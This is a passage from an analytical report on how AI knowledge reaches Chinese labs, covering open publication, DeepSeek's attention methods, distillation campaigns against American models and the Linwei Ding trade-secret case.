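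Releasing weights did not make a company transparent in other ways. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential publishers of weights, had an average transparency score of 30. Wan and colleagues placed them in a middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which keep their flagship models closed. The whole group averaged 36, so those four must have averaged about 40.

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behavior. Wan and colleagues revised the criteria in 2025, adding questions on how companies acquire data, and included DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. The index also gives credit for disclosures that wouldn't help a competitor, such as an explanation of a usage policy. Training data and training computation, which are more relevant to a company trying to catch up, were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Even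 AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 66 in two years, stopped disclosing its training computation after 2024.

### Liang Wenfeng's estimate of a fourfold gap

Outsiders can't measure what this unpublished knowledge is worth, because they would have to compare laboratories that don't disclose their methods or how much computation they use. The best available figure is the fourfold gap that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek estimated in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and "training dynamics", meaning how efficiently a model learns, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

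The two factors multiply. Suppose the best foreign laboratory can reach some level of capability with 8.4 × 10²³ operations, the amount Meta used for the largest Llama 2. A Chinese laboratory with the less efficient design and training methods would need twice that, or 1.7 × 10²⁴. If it also has to train on twice as many tokens, the computation doubles again, because it is proportional to the number of tokens:

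2 × 2 × (8.4 × 10²³) = 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

With a fourfold handicap in efficiency, a training run that takes 35 days on 2,048 A100 chips would take 140. The 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent company had bought would have done the work of 2,500 in the best foreign laboratory. Liang told the interviewer that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Lower efficiency made that chip shortage much worse.

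Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, the fourfold gap Liang estimated equals two halvings, or about 16 months. In the same interview, Liang mentioned the common view that Chinese AI was one or two years behind, which is at least consistent with his figures.

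Liang's figures are one well-informed guess. He said "might", and he had no access to internal information from OpenAI or Google. Better data makes training more efficient, so his two factors may partly measure the same advantage. Some of the gap may also have come from a lack of good Chinese text or experienced staff, which reading OpenAI's internal documents would not have fixed. A factor of four is therefore closer to an upper limit on the value of unpublished knowledge in mid-2024 than to a direct estimate.

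Within six months DeepSeek had overtaken the best open American model on this measure. It used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights active for each token. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than eleven times as many, but DeepSeek reported that V3's base model beat Llama's on most tests. According to Lambert, if not for Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one by October 2026.

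That comparison is with Meta, but Liang was talking about the best foreign laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published how much computation went into their recent models, so outsiders cannot work out whether the factor of four has fallen to two or disappeared. Leading open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months, but that lag can come from having fewer chips as well as from knowing less.

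### Why published technology still takes time to copy

The interviewer reminded Liang of an earlier remark that technology has no absolute secrets. Liang agreed, but added that "replication requires time and cost". He said that Nvidia's graphics chips, for example, contained no secrets in theory, but a competitor would have to assemble a team from scratch and catch up with the next generation of chips while Nvidia was already working on it.

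In May 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, a method that compresses the keys and values of earlier tokens so that they take up only 5 to 13 percent of the memory ordinary attention requires. Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had studied how attention mechanisms were evolving and wanted to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Someone who reads the paper gets the finished formula and skips most of those months, but doesn't get the team's experience of the versions that failed. That experience would help them fix the method when it behaves badly in a different model, or invent its successor.

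Liang saw this experience as DeepSeek's real protection from competitors. When the interviewer asked whether others would soon copy the new attention method, he answered that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantages were the know-how that colleagues accumulate and an organization able to keep innovating. A company gives away little of this tacit knowledge when it publishes a paper.

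It suits Liang to believe that the value lies elsewhere, because DeepSeek gives its models away and he said that publishing helps attract talented people. But the theory also fits DeepSeek's staff. Nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad, so these engineers had built up their know-how in China, from published work and their own experiments. Engineers could evidently acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work themselves, if they had the chips and the time, without a colleague who had worked at an American laboratory.

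### What OpenAI revealed by announcing o1

A company that keeps its methods secret still has to tell customers what its product can do, and competitors learn from that. OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. It also published charts showing that the score kept rising with more training or more time to think.

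OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

Even so, the announcement changed what a competitor should do. In an invented example, a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that gives it a 10 percent chance of success expects to get back $5 million and should use its chips for something else. If another company then shows that the approach works, without explaining how, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 60 percent. The expected return is then $30 million, which makes the project worth doing.

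DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after the debut of OpenAI's o1 and released R1, with its weights and a detailed report, on 20 January 2025. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, congratulated the company and wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

DeepSeek's researchers had already published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Even after the announcement, DeepSeek had to do a good deal of searching for a method that worked. It tried step-by-step scoring and tree search, which many outsiders had guessed o1 relied on, but neither succeeded. DeepSeek succeeded with the simpler method of rewarding correct final answers on a very large scale.

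## Chinese labs as publishers of papers and weights

DeepSeek spared other laboratories much of that search by publishing R1's weights and training method. Chinese companies had released models since 2023, but until 2024 developers elsewhere mostly built on Llama or Mistral models. Chinese models have since become the most common starting point, and Chinese laboratories now take many of their methods from one another.

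### Downloads of Chinese and American models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's own download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For most comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

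Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. Over the whole period, the Chinese share was 6.3 percent and the American share 27.5 percent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14 percent in the latest year. More than half of that year's downloads went to models from individuals and international online groups. Many of these individuals and groups repackage or adapt other developers' models, so the national shares leave out a good deal of indirect use.

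In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked only language models, about 1,500 of them from known developers. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads against 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Llama. Of the fine-tuned and adapted versions uploaded in February 2026, 69 percent were based on Qwen and 11 percent on Llama, whose share had peaked at 44 percent in August 2024.

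Small models inflate this lead. Lambert and Brand count every request for a file, including those from automated tests, which tend to use small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer had as many downloads as everything from six competing companies combined. American developers did better among large models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for models of their size, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell well short of its benchmark.

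Lambert and Brand also used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8 to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues had rejected the same source because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models. China leads on all these measures, but the size of its lead varies widely between them.

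### Chinese models in scientific papers and patents

Download counts don't show whether anyone used a model. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) looked for evidence of use by searching the full texts of 21 million scientific articles for model names. Trained classifiers then discarded names that meant something else, such as the animal llama, and models that the researchers had discussed but not used. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that reported research done with a language model. Dunivin, who works at the University of Stuttgart, also used a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to label the passages on which the classifiers were trained.

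Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several, since researchers who compare models tend to include all the well-known ones. In 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0 percent of the single-family papers and Llama in 8.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2 percent, down from 80.9 percent in 2023. Open-weight models together appeared in 44.0 percent, and Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of that use, or about 27 percent of all single-family papers.

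Much of this use took place in China. Dunivin estimated that in 2026, 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, after adjusting for date and research field. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9.2 percent, up from 0.3 percent in 2023. The comparison is rough because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen.

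Jin and colleagues found a smaller national divide, with Chinese and American researchers mentioning Chinese open models at similar rates. But they searched only titles and abstracts on arXiv and counted any mention, so Dunivin's figures are better evidence of which models researchers chose to use.

They also examined papers by researchers at 46 corporate groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese. Researchers at American companies wrote about Chinese models too, though they somewhat preferred American ones. By contrast, the full texts of US patents and patent applications often mentioned Llama, ChatGPT and Claude, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek.

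Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and compliance rules keep the names of Chinese models out of patents, which would then understate how much American businesses use these models. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Airbnb's chief executive had described its customer service agent as relying heavily on Qwen. Delay could also explain part of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most applications that mention DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, would not have appeared before July 2026. ChatGPT and Llama were released about two years earlier than R1.

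### How multi-head latent attention saves memory

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) shrinks the cache of keys and values, as grouped-query attention does, but without making heads share them. Each head has its own keys and values, which the model stores in compressed form:

c = W₁h

keys = W₂c

values = W₃c

Here h is a token's list of numbers in one layer, 7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V3. The matrix W₁ compresses it into c, a list of only 512 numbers that goes into the cache. W₂ and W₃ expand c into keys and values for all 128 heads. Because the model learns all three matrices in training, it also learns which information it can do without.

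The program can skip the expansion because multiplying a query q by a key W₂c gives the same result as multiplying W₂ᵀq by c. It can convert the query once and compare it directly with the compressed lists. RoPE, the word-order method from Shenzhen, would prevent this shortcut because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek therefore leaves c unrotated and stores a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, to record the position.

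The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) show how much this saves. Ordinary attention with 128 heads of 128 numbers would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 + 64 = 576, or 57 times fewer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up

61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes.

That is less than a third of what Yi-34B needs, although DeepSeek-V3 has about 20 times as many weights. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 327,680 bytes per token for Qwen2.5 72B and 516,096 for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. For a text of 128,000 tokens, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache at 66.1 gigabytes for the same Llama model and 8.8 for DeepSeek-V2, the first model with MLA. With MLA, the same chips can therefore hold several times as many long conversations at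 once.

### DeepSeek's sparse attention

MLA reduces what a model stores about each earlier token, but the model still compares every new token with all of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of this work. A small added component, the "lightning indexer", scores how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

score(t, s) = w₁ max(q₁ · k, 0) + w₂ max(q₂ · k, 0) + …

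The indexer computes several short queries and their weightings from token t, and a short key from token s. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one token in 64 at the end of a text of 131,072 tokens.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where full attention would concentrate. It then trained the whole model with the selection switched on for another 943.7 billion tokens. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor and cost much less to run on long texts. DeepSeek also released working code, so other engineers did not have to guess at details.

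The method still requires computation that grows quickly with the length of the text. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer has to score every earlier token in every layer, which takes up a significant part of the attention computation in very long texts.

### How Z.ai adapted DeepSeek's methods

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, used both methods in GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model released with open weights in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's report, shows that copying MLA took some work. Z.ai trains its models with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting weights, and a model with MLA trained this way scored 48.9 on a set of reasoning problems and 33.5 on a programming test, compared with 53.3 and 38.5 for grouped-query attention. The engineers recovered about two-thirds of each loss by having Muon adjust each head's part of the expansion matrices separately. They also used a third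 fewer heads, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit Nvidia's H800 chip.

Sparse attention caused less trouble. Z.ai had tried several other ways to reduce the computation that attention requires in a smaller model, and all of them made the model worse at finding details in long texts. With DeepSeek's two-stage procedure, Z.ai needed only 20 billion tokens for the second stage, about 2 percent of what DeepSeek had used, and the model performed about as well as with full attention. Z.ai says the method halves the chip cost of handling 128,000 tokens. The published procedure may explain only part of the reduction in training, since DeepSeek could have trained for longer than necessary.

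Z.ai later modified the method. *LongStraw* (2026) found from GLM-5.2's configuration that 21 of its 78 layers compute an index and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. Because DeepSeek-V3.2's weights are public, *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) could test this kind of sharing on that model. It found no clear loss on three sets of long-text tasks when a quarter of the layers computed an index. When only one layer in 32 did so, without further training, the score on one set fell by 29.8 points.

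Other Chinese laboratories are working on the same problem. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) both cite DeepSeek and Z.ai. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) cites DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba alongside Google. These citations show only that the researchers knew of one another's work, whereas Z.ai's report documents adoption.

### Why Chinese companies publish

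In a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect for it. He called open source more of a cultural matter than a commercial one. He thought China had relied on Western innovation for 30 years and should start contributing, and he hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models. He underestimated the loss, since Z.ai, a direct competitor, now uses two of DeepSeek's main inventions.

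By 2026 Liang could make more of a business case. In July, minutes of his meeting with investors leaked online. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told them that business customers were DeepSeek's biggest source of revenue and apparently put this revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the year. DeepSeek's license lets companies run its models on their own machines for free, so ChinaTalk infers that these customers pay DeepSeek to run the models for them. That is plausible because the models are large. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and eight 80-gigabyte chips hold only 640. But Liang was trying to attract investment, so he had good reason to stress the revenue.

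Liang also expected China to become a "token factory" for the world, driving down the price of AI as it had the price of manufactured goods. He said DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. Open models can help that industry because any chipmaker can adapt its software to run them. Z.ai had GLM-5 working on seven Chinese chip platforms when it released the model.

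Free weights also help a company with few chips reach foreign users, who can run the models on their own chips. Chan argues that Chinese companies have put adoption first and have won over cost-conscious developers from Japan to Africa. American companies mostly sell access to closed models, and they earn far more directly from their models than Chinese companies do.

The Chinese government encourages open releases. Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made open source part of national digital strategy. The "AI Plus" policy of 2025 called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem", and Xi Jinping endorsed open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Officials see openness partly as a route to self-reliance, because a foreign supplier cannot withdraw a model that already runs on Chinese machines. But Jin and colleagues do not show that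 these policies caused any particular release. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, paid for its early models, and Liang had his own reasons for publishing them. Beijing could also restrict releases.

### American and Chinese contributions to GLM-5

The claim that theft is unnecessary because knowledge spreads legally was originally about American knowledge reaching China. GLM-5 shows how hard it has become to separate the American knowledge from the rest.

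| Part of GLM-5 | Where Z.ai got it | Earlier American work |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed keys and values | DeepSeek | Google's multi-query and grouped-query attention |
| Selecting 2,048 tokens | DeepSeek | OpenAI's sparse transformers (2019) |
| Predicting several tokens at once | DeepSeek | Research at Meta (2024) |
| Filter for web pages | DCLM, a mostly American research project | – |

A model runs faster if it predicts several tokens at once, drafting them with little compute and then checking them together. Zhao and colleagues write that a paper by Gloeckle and others at Meta inspired DeepSeek's version. Z.ai then changed how the model learns to draft. On Z.ai's own test prompts, its GLM-5 accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The idea is American, the version Z.ai started from is Chinese, and both DeepSeek and Z.ai improved it, so any percentage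 split of the credit between the two countries would be arbitrary.

If American companies had stopped publishing in 2023, 01.AI would have lost the design of its model and most of the software around it. In 2026, Z.ai would still have had DeepSeek's papers, code and weights. This strengthens part of the claim, because Chinese developers now have a second source of published methods, which would remain if more American companies followed Meta in closing their best models.

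However, Chinese laboratories can only learn from each other what at least one of them already knows. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported that closed models seemed to be pulling further ahead of open ones. It attributed this to open models' inefficient attention, too little computation after pretraining, and weaker performance as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. DeepSeek had access to everything its Chinese competitors had published, but this had not closed the gap.

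An open release can also pass on knowledge that its publisher did not obtain openly. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations, but that American companies had also documented large-scale distillation of their models. If a Chinese company trains a model partly on the outputs of a closed American one and then releases the weights, everyone who legally downloads them gets some of the benefit.

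## What distillation and theft are known to have added

Chinese laboratories have used published papers, code and weights, and have also trained their models on the answers of closed American models. American companies and agencies have published figures for how many answers Chinese companies collected, but nobody has published a measurement of how much those answers helped. In the clearest proven theft, a Google engineer took information about chips and data centers. No Chinese model has been publicly confirmed to be built on stolen frontier weights.

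### What a model learns from another model's answers

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to write the same text. The training reduces

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gives to the second, and so on. A token to which the student gives 10 percent adds 2.3 to the total before the division by n, and one to which it gives 60 percent adds 0.5. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including the steps of a solution if the teacher shows them.

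Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small distillation project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can train on a saved answer as often as it likes.

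A teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which open releases usually leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories used its Claude models for grading as well as for answers. A student trained on grades can do more than copy the teacher, because a good solution is rewarded even if the teacher would have written a different one.

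The teacher's answers do not contain its weights, its training data or the software that ran its chips. The developer still needs a capable base model and the computing power to train it, and the student learns mainly about the subjects the developer asked about. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had learned its style much better than its knowledge, and they hardly improved on tests that the copied answers did not cover.

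Step-by-step reasoning seems to transfer better than short answers, judging by the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. But those models were also stronger before that training than the models of 2023.

### What American companies and agencies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. Anthropic attributed the exchanges to the three companies with "high confidence", based mostly on technical data about the requests, but did not include that data in its report.

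In the smallest campaign, DeepSeek's staff used Claude to grade answers and to write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A student model can learn from this reasoning if the steps are sound, even though it isn't a record of how Claude reached the answer. The staff also had Claude draft replies to politically sensitive questions in terms Chinese censors would accept, which has little to do with catching up in capability.

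The US House Select Committee on China took up the accusations in April. Six of the eight findings in its report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), concern chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing, and one concerns distillation. The committee cited Anthropic's figures and a Google report of a campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini to extract its reasoning. Google had said that such campaigns did not come only from China.

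OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions to collect reasoning outputs, and that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with OpenAI's own models. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing and any company that trains on web pages will take in some of it. DeepSeek's researchers gave that explanation when *Nature* published their R1 paper in September 2025, and denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

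The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

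| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Accusation by the NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini for M2 |
| Alibaba | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve programming and customer service |
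| StepFun | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | – | Used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, as well as Claude |

Some of the agencies' claims conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the twelve models came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so they cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released during 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also on the list, came out in late September, after the period they give.

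The document's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive license. Anyone may run that model and train on its answers, so this entry is legal diffusion. For MiniMax, the document also includes the company's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check its own software, which is not distillation. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the document for exactly which outputs went into which model.

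### How much the outputs helped

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns and do not measure its effect on any model.

The outputs were a very small part of the training text by volume. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced 5,000 tokens, a generous assumption, the total would be 750 million tokens, about 0.005 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At the same rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would produce 65 billion tokens, still far too few to pretrain a leading model.

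The numbers look much larger when compared with the amounts of data used for fine-tuning. MiniMax had about 16 times as many exchanges as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to teach smaller models to reason. Not every exchange yields a usable example, but Anthropic counted only the exchanges it noticed on its own service, and the companies may have collected more from OpenAI and Google.

MiniMax's conduct is better evidence that the outputs were useful. When Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A company would be unlikely to do that if it could get the same results from published methods and its own models.

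In testimony to the Select Committee in April, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". He attributed the small gap between Chinese and American models to a likely combination of more efficient designs, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that distilled models lack the full capabilities of the American ones but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

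A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer. So does Anthropic, which competes with these companies and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls.

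More public evidence supports the two anonymous developers' sources. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its way of selecting tokens are visible in its released models, and Z.ai got both to work in its own model. Nobody could have obtained those designs by asking Claude for answers to programming problems. Distillation probably helped most with programming and the use of software tools. These were the main targets of Moonshot and MiniMax, and few companies publish their training tasks for them. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that.

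The agencies also object to DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.6 million for training V3, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

### Why distillation is neither legal diffusion nor theft

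OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models' answers to customers rather than publishing them. Their terms restrict using those answers to build competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that trains on Claude's answers without permission is acting against Anthropic's wishes.

But the company has received text that the seller's servers sent in reply to its questions, usually for a fee. It has not stolen unpublished weights, code or documents. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. Breaking a seller's terms is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, although using a false identity to get an account may break other laws.

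The House Select Committee on China placed distillation in a part of its report called "What China Must Steal", but said that it was using "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that existing law does not always clearly cover the conduct. It asked Congress to define unauthorized distillation as a controlled technology transfer. It also wanted the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors, who would decide whether espionage and computer fraud laws apply.

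Press coverage has sometimes described distillation as hacking. The Washington Examiner reported that Kratsios had accused foreign entities of "cracking into" American networks to extract models. In the passage of the memorandum that Lawfare quoted, he accuses them of campaigns "to distill US frontier AI systems", which does not require breaking into a network.

The day after the American agencies' announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce defended distillation as a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The Foreign Ministry said China's progress came from its own technological strength and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to *China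 hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026).

The Commerce Ministry is right about distillation as a technique, which Anthropic itself calls widely used and legitimate, but that does not answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts and broken terms. Chinese officials came closer to addressing it in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

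Some Chinese researchers have openly reported using the outputs of American models. Reuters found examples in published papers, including one from April 2025 in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers also warned that too much distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

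### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and began founding his own. He copied the documents to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

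The documents described how Google builds and runs the computers that train its models. They covered its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, and the network cards that connect machines. They also covered the software that lets thousands of chips communicate and work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights or training data among the documents' contents.

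Google has published papers on the general design of its TPUs, but not documentation this detailed. The material could have helped a developer get more work out of its chips, which no Llama release would do. Some of it would have been hard to use elsewhere, because a start-up needs a manufacturer to turn a chip design into chips, and software written for Google's machines needs a good deal of adaptation to run on others.

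On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice pointed to his application for a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

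On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the seven theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The Select Committee's report cites the case as the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the report came out four months before the ruling.

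Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Justice Department's account of the trial does not mention him building one, or any Chinese company training a model with the stolen material. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his remaining convictions.

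### The missing case of stolen weights

As of December 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, and no confirmed case involving a Chinese model has become public since. The Select Committee, which set out to document what China steals, described smuggled chips, distillation and the Ding case, but no stolen weights.

Weights have leaked in other ways. The first LLaMA leaked within days of Meta sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, someone at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Anyone could download the two models from the internet, but neither was the strongest of its time.

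The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Someone who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI's executives had told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

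Prosecutions also take time. Ding began copying documents in May 2022, and the public learned of it from his indictment in March 2024. If an intelligence service stole a model, American agencies that found out might keep the theft secret to avoid revealing how they knew. The thieves could use the model privately or train another model on its outputs, and the stolen weights would not appear in a public release.

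There are some reasons to doubt that the leading Chinese models are copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can compare Chinese open-weight models with their own private weights and would have a strong motive to announce a match, but none has done so. The distillation campaigns also suggest that the companies behind them did not have the weights they wanted. If MiniMax could have run Claude on its own machines, it would have had little reason to send Claude 13 million requests, or to switch to the new version within a day of its release. This second argument applies only to the companies caught distilling and the models they queried, not to theft by a military or intelligence agency.

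## Whether legal diffusion makes theft redundant

If Chinese laboratories could get nearly everything worth stealing from published papers, code and weights, it would hardly matter whether an undetected theft had taken place. That claim combines four premises:

- Developers publish most of the knowledge that goes into a good model.
- Competitors soon rediscover the rest.
- Using this knowledge takes skill, which Chinese laboratories have.
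- A shortage of chips holds those laboratories back more than a shortage of knowledge.

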